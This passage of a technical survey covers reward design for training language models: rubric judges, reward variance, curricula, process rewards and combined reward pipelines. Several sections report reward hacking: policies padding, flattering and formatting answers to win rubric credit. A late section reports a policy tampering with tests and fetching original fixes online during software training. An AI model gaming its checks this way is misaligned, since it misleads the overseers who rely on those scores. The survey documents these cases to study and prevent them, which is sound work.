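For robots and image generators, the judge can be a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. One method scores how closely a camera image matches a description, such as "a robot at the door beside a clean rug". This can supply a reward at every step without any code for detecting rugs. Another method uses the model's answers to questions about a video of the whole run. Both methods depend on what the camera shows, so a robot isn't penalized for crossing the rug out of view. The maze-drawing video model described earlier also learned to exploit its AI judge. Shan and Shao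 list several 2026 methods that use rubrics to train vision-language models, including one that plans a checklist and then verifies it, and one for audio models with criteria about sound. This work is newer than the research on text, and there is less evidence about how reliable such judges remain when models are trained against them.

### How policies exploit rubrics

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to questions from a different benchmark. On hard HealthBench questions, both judges' scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy rose at first. At about step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. Because the gap widened, it can't be explained by the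 training judge being too generous by a fixed amount. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with preference models.

To find out what the judges were getting wrong, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

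The errors fell into three groups of similar size. Judges accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required drugs. They gave credit for points that a response implied but never stated. They also accepted text that was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The more accurate judge made far fewer mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Even an accurate judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical responses from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against those from the original model. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

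This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% went to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided a fault. During training, responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. It is easier to list what a good response should mention than every way it could go wrong. This evidence is correlational, and the models on the panel may share biases. Still, it exposes a gap in the study by Plesner and colleagues, whose reference judges used the same kind of rubric to score policies and so could miss damage the rubrics don't mention. On PRBench, their policies' responses roughly doubled in length, until many hit the 5,000-token limit.

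The two studies conflict less than they seem to on the cost of grading, because an inexpensive judge can be accurate. GPT-OSS-120B, the accurate judge in one study, is among the inexpensive graders in the other.

### Defences tested in 2026

A more accurate judge is the simplest defence. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science.

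Another defence is to stop training in time, but the training judge's score can't show when to stop because it keeps rising. The same team found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy absorbs the criteria. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score and was smallest within 100 training steps of that score's peak.

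The third method in *Rubric Dropout*, which gives the paper its name, hides a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. If "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy can earn that credit on all of them by opening every response with a bulleted summary. Hiding the criterion some of the time makes this trick less reliable. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. Late in training, policies trained with about half the criteria hidden received higher average scores from the stronger judge than those trained without dropout, 57.4 versus 50.4 on science and 30.1 versus 28.2 on medicine, although the smallest policy gained nothing on medicine. But the science policy trained without dropout had reached 67.5 earlier in its run. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and stopping near the peak would have worked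 better.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken this defence. If two criteria test the same thing and each is independently hidden half the time, both are hidden in only a quarter of steps. The researchers therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's score further.

To develop detectors for reward hacking, researchers need cases where they know what the policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test environment that plants known biases in a judge, along with an automated system that detects when a policy starts to exploit them. It names flattery, self-praise and padding as typical exploits.

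Researchers can also attack a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model search for flawed responses that the rubric rewards, then revise the rubric until they lose marks, for up to seven rounds. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name. On nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. They also produced the best policy in 13 of 15 training comparisons. In the main tests, however, the same language model wrote the attacks, confirmed the faults and reviewed the repairs, so the rubric would still miss any mistake that this model can't recognise.

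## What makes a reward easy to optimise?

Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and gives a reward only at the end. A policy that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) attempts. An attempt with 19 correct choices gets zero reward, the same as an attempt with none.

A reward after each correct choice removes this problem. If the run continues after a mistake, a single attempt reveals the right option at every step. But the designer has to get 20 rewards right instead of one. If each has a 5% chance of favouring the wrong option, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%. If even one is wrong, a policy that maximises these rewards will always fail the task.

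### Reward variance

Since a policy learns by comparing attempts, it matters how much their rewards differ. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured this by the variance of the rewards. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$, this is

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x, y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x, y) - \bar{r}(x))^2\big],$$

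where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses drawn from the policy. A reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, ignores the size of these differences.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to gains in both the true reward and the reward used in training. It holds because low variance makes the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, very small and keeps it from growing quickly. Actual training can take much longer than the bound. The proof assumes exact gradients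 and very small updates.

A reward model can therefore rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four essays. One grader scores them 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, in the correct order. Another gives the best essay 1, the second-best 0, the third-best 0.01 and the worst 0.02. The second grader orders only three of the six pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is about 1,500 times as large, so the minimum time is about 11 times as long with the first grader. GRPO, which divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, would widen the first grader's small gaps, but it would also amplify any noise in the scores.

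Razin and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for each response. For any such starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with another that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly raises it fast.

They then tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. A sixth proxy kept the true reward's ranking but moved the scores closer together. The researchers put all these rewards on a common scale, and the table shows some of them.

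| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

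The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy across both kinds of response. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation does not mean accuracy is harmful.

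During the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But the gains from proxies levelled off sooner, and with longer training the true reward could fall as the policy began to exploit the proxy's errors.

High variance does not guarantee a better policy either. In a second experiment with four publicly available reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it raised their proxy reward the most, but this did not carry over to the true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, since a model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses may give nearly equal scores to another's. This may help explain why benchmark accuracy predicted so little about the policies that Malik and colleagues trained.

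### Pass rates

If a checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the reward has variance $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the policy's pass rate on the problem. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this variance is highest when the policy passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails. GRPO learns from a group of $G$ answers only if the group contains both a pass and a fail, which happens with probability $1 - p^G - (1 - p)^G$.

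| Pass rate | Variance | Chance that 8 answers include both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 8% |

On the task with 20 choices, only about one group in 131,000 would contain a success. Even problems that the policy sometimes solves can be poor training material. *SPEED-RL* (2025) proves that noise dominates the estimated gradient when the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%.

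### Choosing problems the policy can learn from

One response is to keep the reward and change which questions the policy trains on. While developing *DAPO*, a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed that their policy answered a growing number of questions correctly on every attempt, so fewer questions in each batch contributed to the update. They introduced dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws more questions until the batch contains only mixed groups.

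With ordinary GRPO, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 30% on the 2024 AIME. Four changes to clipping, the treatment of overlong answers and the weighting of tokens raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%. Because dynamic sampling came last, its eight-point gain may depend partly on the other changes.

Finding mixed groups takes many samples when problems are hard. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a policy with a 10% pass rate needs about 10 answers on average to produce both a success and a failure. By the same formula, it needs about 100 at a 1% pass rate. In the *DAPO* experiments, the extra sampling hardly changed total training time, because the policy needed fewer updates and the longest answers already took up most of the generation time. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, reports substantial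 overhead and argues that cleaner gradients don't guarantee better performance on the task.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling also puts too much emphasis on avoiding wrong answers. With groups of 8 and a pass rate of 10%, it multiplies the average penalty for a wrong answer by 1.92 and leaves the average reward for a correct one almost unchanged. They doubled the advantage of correct answers on questions with a pass rate below half. On models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks by about 5 points over the best existing variant. Their explanation is less convincing than the gain, because dynamic sampling doesn't change any advantage within a group that has both correct and wrong answers. The average penalty rises only because wrong answers with zero advantage drop out of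 the calculation.

Dynamic sampling also skips any question that the policy never solves. *PVPO* (2025) runs a larger model on these questions. If the larger model solves one, its solution replaces one of the policy's own answers in the group, so the group's only success comes from a demonstration.

A curriculum instead adjusts the difficulty as the policy improves. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model started a task with three-letter words and moved on to longer words whenever its performance passed 70%. It learned faster than a model that trained on all lengths from the start and did better even on the longest words.

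Designers may not need an explicit schedule if the problems cover a smooth range of difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Learning to multiply short numbers made longer ones learnable, and progress was steady. When the training set skipped intermediate lengths, performance on long numbers stayed flat for long periods and sometimes never improved.

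Under the variance formula, the best problems have a pass rate near one half, but slightly harder ones may work better. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, repeatedly re-estimated each problem's pass rate during training on GSM8K. Training only on medium problems gave 64.5% accuracy, moving on to somewhat harder ones gave 65.9%, and moving a stage beyond that gave 64.1%. These differences are small and averaged over three runs. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also found that problems a model could solve within a limited number of attempts helped more than those it kept failing.

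The same idea applies to rubrics. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts prompts to the policy so that its responses earn different rubric scores.

These methods don't change the reward, so they don't add a loophole to it. But they only work if the policy can solve at least some of the problems. If it can't solve any, the designer has to find a denser signal.

### Rewards for getting closer

When the goal is a state, such as standing at the door, the obvious dense reward is the negative of the distance to it. Yu and colleagues write it as

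$$R(s, g) = -d(\phi(s), \psi(g)),$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ convert the current state $s$ and the goal $g$ into a form in which a program can compare them. The distance $d$ can be spatial, such as the gap between two positions, or temporal, which reflects how long the agent would take to get there.

Spatial distance can mislead the agent. Suppose a thin wall separates the robot from the door in the next cell, and the way round takes nine steps. The first four lead away from the door, so the distances after each step are 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the total reward is −24. A robot that stays beside the wall gets −1 per step, so it scores higher in any run shorter than 24 steps. Even in longer runs, the reward falls for four steps before the robot finds out that the detour works. Temporal distance would fall with every step of the detour, but someone has to know the routes or train a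 model to estimate them. Using either distance as a potential in potential-based shaping would leave the best policy unchanged.

Hindsight relabelling gets more information from failed runs. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as hindsight experience replay. The policy receives the goal as an input along with the state. If a robot sets out for a door and ends up at a window, the algorithm stores the run a second time with the window as the goal and gives it the reward for success. The robot learns how to reach the window, and what it learns about moving around the room can later help it reach the door.

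Relabelling works if one goal can replace another and a program can recompute the reward. It is much harder to apply to mathematical proofs, because a wrong proof is seldom a correct proof of something else useful. Relabelling can also mislead training when the outcome was due to chance. If the robot reached the window because it slipped, the relabelled run gives credit to moves that would usually lead elsewhere.

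Curiosity bonuses reward unfamiliar or unpredictable states and need no goal. They are most useful when many sequences of actions lead to the same few states. A robot in a room of 100 cells has about a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves, but a bonus for rarely visited cells can lead it through all 100 fairly quickly. In the task with 20 choices, every sequence might lead to a different state, so the agent could still have to visit a million states.

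The main risk of an exploration bonus is that it distracts the agent from its task. An agent with a bonus for prediction errors may stand and watch a television showing random static, because the static never becomes predictable. A bonus based on visit counts fades as states become familiar, so the agent gradually goes back to pursuing the task reward.

### Rewards for each step of reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a language model's solution, which makes it a dense alternative to checking the final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues compared reward models trained on step labels with reward models trained on labels for whole solutions. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data they used, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. *TextualVerifier* (2025) cites 78.2% accuracy on MATH for their process reward model.

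That success came from using the model to choose among finished solutions. Training a policy against step scores has been harder, and DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) traced much of the difficulty to summing the scores, as reinforcement learning normally does. For example, one response might solve a problem in three steps that score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, totalling 2.3, while another restates the problem in ten steps that score 0.6 each, totalling 6, and never answers it. In their experiments, policies trained on the sum learned to write introductory thinking without solving anything, and training collapsed almost at once.

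Their remedy is to score a response by its worst step, which gives the first response 0.7 and the second 0.6. With this change, training on step scores alone matched the results of training on verifiable rewards in about 30% as many training steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B also used verifiable rewards for a tenth of the data, and averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks.

Some policies still exploited the scores by shrinking their answers to a single step or to nothing. Averaging the step scores has a similar weakness. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward weighted 40% on the average step score and 60% on an overall verdict led the policy to write more and more steps. Another formula, which had no penalty based on the number of steps, led it to put everything into one step.

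Labelling each step by hand, as people did for Lightman and colleagues, also takes a lot of expert time. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes an automatic method, Math-Shepherd, which samples several continuations from each step and counts how many reach the right answer, but labelling one 20-step solution with 8 continuations per step takes 160 further attempts. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this method can also miss a mistake if the model often recovers from it, because it judges a step by whether a correct continuation exists. LeanPRM instead uses the Lean proof assistant to label steps, then trains a model on those labels to check proofs in ordinary language.

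Sampling continuations is usually impossible for a physical robot. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that nobody can repeatedly return a robot and its surroundings to the same state to see how often the robot succeeds from there.

Results from 2026 suggest that step rewards work best as a supplement. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) tested them on agents that gather evidence before answering.

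| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.78 |
| Steps only, checked against known correct evidence | 47.27 |
| Final answer only | 57.73 |
| Final answer, plus steps scored by a model judge | 58.28 |
| Final answer, plus steps checked by the paper's own verifier | 60.18 |
| Final answer, plus steps checked against known correct evidence | 61.40 |

Even accurate step rewards achieved almost nothing on their own, probably because collecting the right evidence is only part of answering a question. Combined with a reward for the answer, they added 3.67 points, but most of that gain disappeared when a model judge scored the steps.

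A useful process reward can also become harmful later in training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent received a process reward with a fixed weight alongside its outcome reward. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence with its tools but often stopped before producing a final result. Lowering the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, but the agent's average score on the first three types of task was only 0.568, against 0.559 with the outcome reward alone.

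Step checks can be a condition for the outcome reward instead of a bonus. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a reward that gives credit for a correct answer only if every step is also correct. A policy then gains nothing from adding extra steps and can't get credit for a lucky guess. But the reward is also sparser, because fewer attempts earn it.

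### When the designer's own objective is not the best reward

All these additions help a learner that can't find the best behaviour from the designer's objective alone. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, returned to the idea of an optimal reward but replaced evolutionary fitness with a designer's objective. The optimal reward problem is then to find the internal reward that leads an agent to score highest on that objective. The thirst penalty that Singh, Lewis and Barto found is one solution, for an agent with a limited lifetime. Sorg and colleagues studied agents with other limits, such as a short planning horizon, poor memory or an inaccurate model of the world.

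In one experiment, an agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only when they were in the same cell, and it had no memory of where it had already looked. With a reward only for eating, it found about one worm every 116,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random found one every 167. The best internal reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking actions the agent had not tried recently in the same place. With this reward, the agent found a worm every 13 steps. An agent that could remember and reason about where it had looked needed about 9.

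The right bonus depends on the agent's weakness. In another experiment, the agent's sensor could not distinguish two cells in a dark room. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward penalised prediction errors, which is the opposite of a curiosity bonus, and gave a smaller bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. With this reward, the agent took the long way round and ate more than six times as often, within 1% of the best possible rate. The same reward also worked well in a second environment, where a fan made one route hard to use.

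The proxy that beat the true reward early in training in Razin and colleagues' work is a related case, where the limit was the amount of training. A separate reward should lose its advantage as such limits disappear. Sorg and colleagues tested this in a version of the worm task where the agent could always see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The bonus for actions not taken recently helped most at intermediate horizons, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, rewarding it only for eating worked as well as any other reward. A designer who switches to a more capable agent should therefore choose the reward again, and may find that the original objective now works best.

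## How do the sources compare on the same task, and how are they combined?

A fair comparison of reward sources would change only the source of the reward and keep the task, the policy, the training algorithm and the amount of training the same. It would also give each source the same amount of human effort, which is hard because nobody knows in advance how many comparisons one demonstration is worth. Most published experiments control some of these things and let others vary.

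### Learned rewards against the true reward

Christiano and colleagues ran the same algorithm in the same environments with either the environment's own reward or one learned from human comparisons. In a third condition, a program replaced the human judges and always preferred the clip that scored higher on the environment's reward. Including this condition helps separate the effect of human mistakes from the limits of learning from comparisons.

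On the simulated robotics tasks, 1,400 of the program's comparisons led to slightly better results than the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model learned to reward whatever usually comes before a high reward, which made it easier to optimise. On a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons led to much better results than the program's, but the researchers had given the human judges a useful hint by asking them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The simulator's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

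*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to this method and tested the combination on nine games. The agent first learned from recordings of a person playing, then continued training on a reward model fitted to comparisons. The recordings could also supply extra comparisons, in which the person's clip was assumed to be better than the agent's. The combined method beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games and reached superhuman scores in two. Demonstrations helped most in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an untrained agent almost never produces clips worth comparing.

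Each condition used the same agent and games, but the combined method had more data than either source alone. The experiment therefore shows that demonstrations and comparisons complement each other, but not which is more useful per hour of human effort. In most runs, a program rather than a person made the comparisons, using the game score. When the researchers froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch, some agents earned a high learned reward but a low game score.

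Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of good or bad features, and preferences between such features. They simulated all six from known rewards in ten environments, so every kind expressed the same intent. Kinds other than comparisons also produced strong reward models. Because the feedback was simulated, the experiment can't show how long people would take to give each kind or what mistakes they would make, and these often determine which kind a designer can use.

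### Comparisons in language models

Cai and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of several reward sources for language models. They found that rewards from a program's check worked better than rewards from a critic learned from expert answers, and that the critic worked better than fine-tuning on those answers.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics with preference models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They applied every method to the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their own method turned each instruction into a checklist, and model judges and small programs scored responses against it. It was the only method they tried that improved the model on all five benchmarks. But the graders differed in size and training as well as in format, so the checklists may not be the only reason their method did better.

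Another experiment kept the model fixed and varied who wrote the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used human preferences to train a separate model to write rubrics, then used those rubrics to train an agent to research questions and write reports. The agent did better on every dimension of the benchmark than agents trained on rubrics from GPT-5 or from people. But the human rubrics were general, so the result doesn't show that a model writes better criteria than a person writing for each question.

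No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare a preference model, a rubric and a program's check by training the same policy on the same prompts with the same budget. Such a comparison would need tasks that a program can check, and developers have little reason to use anything else on those tasks. Plesner and colleagues held the task and training method fixed, but they varied only the judge that applied the rubrics.

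### Demonstrations first, reward afterwards

Developers can usually combine sources, and the oldest way is to use them in sequence. InstructGPT learned first from demonstrations and then from comparisons, and Tülu 3 added a third stage with verifiable rewards.

Training on demonstrations first makes sense because it raises the pass rate until there are some successes for a checker to reward. Training on that reward can then improve the policy beyond the demonstrations.

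Reinforcement learning can also come first and produce the demonstrations. Microsoft AI (2026) started reinforcement learning on its MAI-Thinking-1 model from a checkpoint that had not been trained on worked reasoning. When a run broke down, or a better base model became available, the team fine-tuned a fresh checkpoint on about a million of the policy's own solutions and resumed reinforcement learning from there. The team could also filter out solutions that showed reward hacking before fine-tuning.

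### A separate reward for each task

Routing sends each prompt to the reward source that suits it, for example an equation to a checker and a poem to a preference model. It fits well with GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt, so a checker's 0 or 1 and a rubric's score out of 12 don't need to be on the same scale.

Some prompts need both a verifiable check and a preference-based reward. If a parent asks how much medicine to give a child, a program could check the dose, but training on that check alone would not reward the policy for a clear explanation or a warning about side effects.

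Training one policy on many routed rewards can also make it worse at some tasks as it improves at others. One remedy is to train a specialist on each kind of task and then merge them, as DeepSeek and Microsoft now do.

### Weighted sums and gates

When a prompt needs several qualities at once, designers usually score each quality and use a weighted sum as the reward. If both correctness and style are scored from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, a wrong answer can still earn up to 0.6 for its style. A gate prevents this by giving incorrect answers no reward.

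| Answer | Correctness | Style | Weighted sum | Sum with a correctness gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but polished | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Right but plain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The sum gives the wrong answer a higher reward than the right one, and the gate reverses the order. Raising the weight on correctness above 0.44 would also reverse it for these two answers, and a weight above 0.5 would rank every right answer above every wrong one, whatever their style.

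With GRPO, even a large weight on correctness doesn't prevent the policy from being trained on style alone. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.99, but all eight answers to a hard question are wrong. Their rewards then differ only because of style, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies those differences, so the policy is trained on the style of wrong answers as strongly as if style were the whole reward. A gate that rewards style only when the answer is correct prevents this, because all eight answers score zero and their rewards provide no training signal.

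The correctness gate makes the reward sparse. On hard problems, most groups of sampled answers contain no right answer, and a gated policy learns nothing from those groups about correctness or style. Verma, who trained models on one or a few GPUs, recommends giving partial credit while the reward is stuck at zero, then adding a correctness gate once the policy starts to hack a reward with several parts. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

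Microsoft AI's formula for MAI-Thinking-1 shows how a sum can be safe without a gate. For most of training, the reward for a response $y$ was

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.5 \max(1 - 0.005\,n,\ 0) - 0.25\,\rho\,\frac{|y|}{\ell_{\max}},$$

where $n$ is the number of non-English words in the reasoning, $\rho$ is the policy's pass rate on the problem, and $|y|/\ell_{\max}$ is the response's length as a share of the maximum. The language term is there because mixed-language reasoning went together with unstable training. The length term discourages rambling, mainly on easy problems. A correct response with 40 foreign words that uses half the permitted length costs 0.1 in length penalty if the pass rate is 80%, for a total of 1.3. At a pass rate of 10%, the penalty is only about 0.01.

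If $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Wrong answers score just under 0.5 at best, and right answers score at least 0.8 because the team trained only on problems with pass rates between 10% and 80%. This filter also removes groups in which every answer is wrong, so the policy never trains on the language and length rewards alone.

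An extra reward term can still do harm if it comes from a less reliable source, as the reward model's score did in the Tülu 3 experiments.

### A blend with a veto

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined an answer check with a rubric to train a model that answers questions about images. Half the reward depended on the final answer and half on the rubric. Most of the rubric's criteria concerned what the image shows, and some named pitfalls, such as inventing a detail. If the judge confirmed a pitfall in a response, the response lost all credit for both the answer and the rubric.

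Unlike a correctness gate, this veto can rank a wrong answer above a right one. A wrong answer that earns 90% of the rubric credit scores 0.45. A right answer that earns 10% scores 0.55, but it drops to 0 if it contains a confirmed pitfall. This suits the method's purpose, which is to stop a model from reaching the right answer by relying on things that are not in the picture, but it would suit an arithmetic tutor less well.

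The experiment also compares the blend with a reward based only on the final answer. The average covers four scores on general and academic questions about images.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 64.93 |
| Reward for the answer | 66.25 |
| Answer and rubric, added into one score | 67.74 |
| Answer and rubric, with separate credit for each criterion | 68.04 |

In the last version, GRPO compared the responses on each criterion separately. When the system could find the sentence that settled the judge's verdict on a criterion, it assigned credit or blame for that criterion only to the text up to that sentence.

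On a second group of tests, covering visual mathematics, charts and logic, the final version scored 62.45 and the answer-only reward scored 61.94. The answer-only reward did better on some of the tests, including one of visual mathematics, where it led by 2.8 points. Tian and colleagues suspect that their rubrics missed or gave the wrong weight to what those tests measure, such as exact symbolic answers.

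All the runs started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same 50,248 examples, with 12 responses to each prompt. But the answer-only run made five updates on each batch of 480 prompts, while the rubric-based run made one on each batch of 192. There was also only one random seed, so part of a gain of one or two points could come from something other than the rubrics. The same large Qwen model, rather than a program, judged both the answers and the rubric criteria. It did not see the image when it applied the rubric, so it could not detect a criterion that described the picture wrongly.

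### What developers now use

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented early example of a pipeline that combines reward sources. After training the model on reasoning, DeepSeek ran a further stage of reinforcement learning in which the reward depended on the type of task. Programs still checked answers in mathematics, code and logic, while reward models trained on preferences scored the helpfulness and safety of responses to general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, and the safety model scored the reasoning as well. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

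For Kimi K2, also reported in 2025, Moonshot AI used the policy itself instead of a separate preference model. On tasks without a checker, the model compared its own responses using rubrics. Moonshot AI also kept training it as a judge on tasks with a checker, so that verified results would improve its judgement on the other tasks.

DeepSeek made a similar change in its next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes scoring easily verified tasks with rules and test cases, and the rest with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself serves as that reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to score answers as well as produce them. DeepSeek dropped conventional preference models because they need extensive human labelling, whereas the new reward model needs only a small, varied set of labels. The company calls the resulting scores highly robust but gives no measurements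 alongside that claim. A policy that scores its own answers may also miss the mistakes it tends to make.

DeepSeek also abandoned the mixed stage it had used for R1. It now trains more than ten specialists, each with its own prompts and rewards, and merges them into one model $\pi$ by minimising

$$L = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$th specialist and $w_i$ its weight. The merged model writes its own responses, and at every token training moves its probabilities toward the specialists'. No reward enters at this stage. The rewards have already shaped the specialists, who now provide guidance at every token instead of one score at the end. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning.

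Microsoft AI trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1. The one for science, mathematics and competitive programming learned from stored answers and test cases, with a model judging some of the answers. The team rewrote most multiple-choice questions in open-ended form because a policy can guess the answer, and did the same with proofs because they are hard to check without a stronger judge. The specialist for software and tool use learned from tests, checks on the final state of a database, and a model's feedback on qualities that are harder to specify, such as whether the policy understood the task. The third specialist covered helpfulness and safety. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* explains that a single reward counted both unsafe answers and needless refusals as defects, according to how much harm they could do. The team then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' outputs and finished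 it with a short round of reinforcement learning.

The software tasks show how much work it can take to build a verifiable reward. Microsoft started with about 4.87 million changes to public software, each linked to a reported problem, and ended up with 265,617 environments that passed its checks. The policy still cheated by looking up the original fix online, searching the project's history for it, and tampering with the tests. The team restricted internet access, deleted the later history, and restored the test files before grading. It also kept using language models to check for other cheating.

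Other developers made different choices in 2026. The table compares their main sources, with DeepSeek-R1 included as the older case.

| Model | Tasks with a checkable outcome | Other tasks | How the developer combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Answer matching and tests | Preference models | Routing within one stage |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and tests | Rubrics, judged by the policy | Specialists, then distillation |
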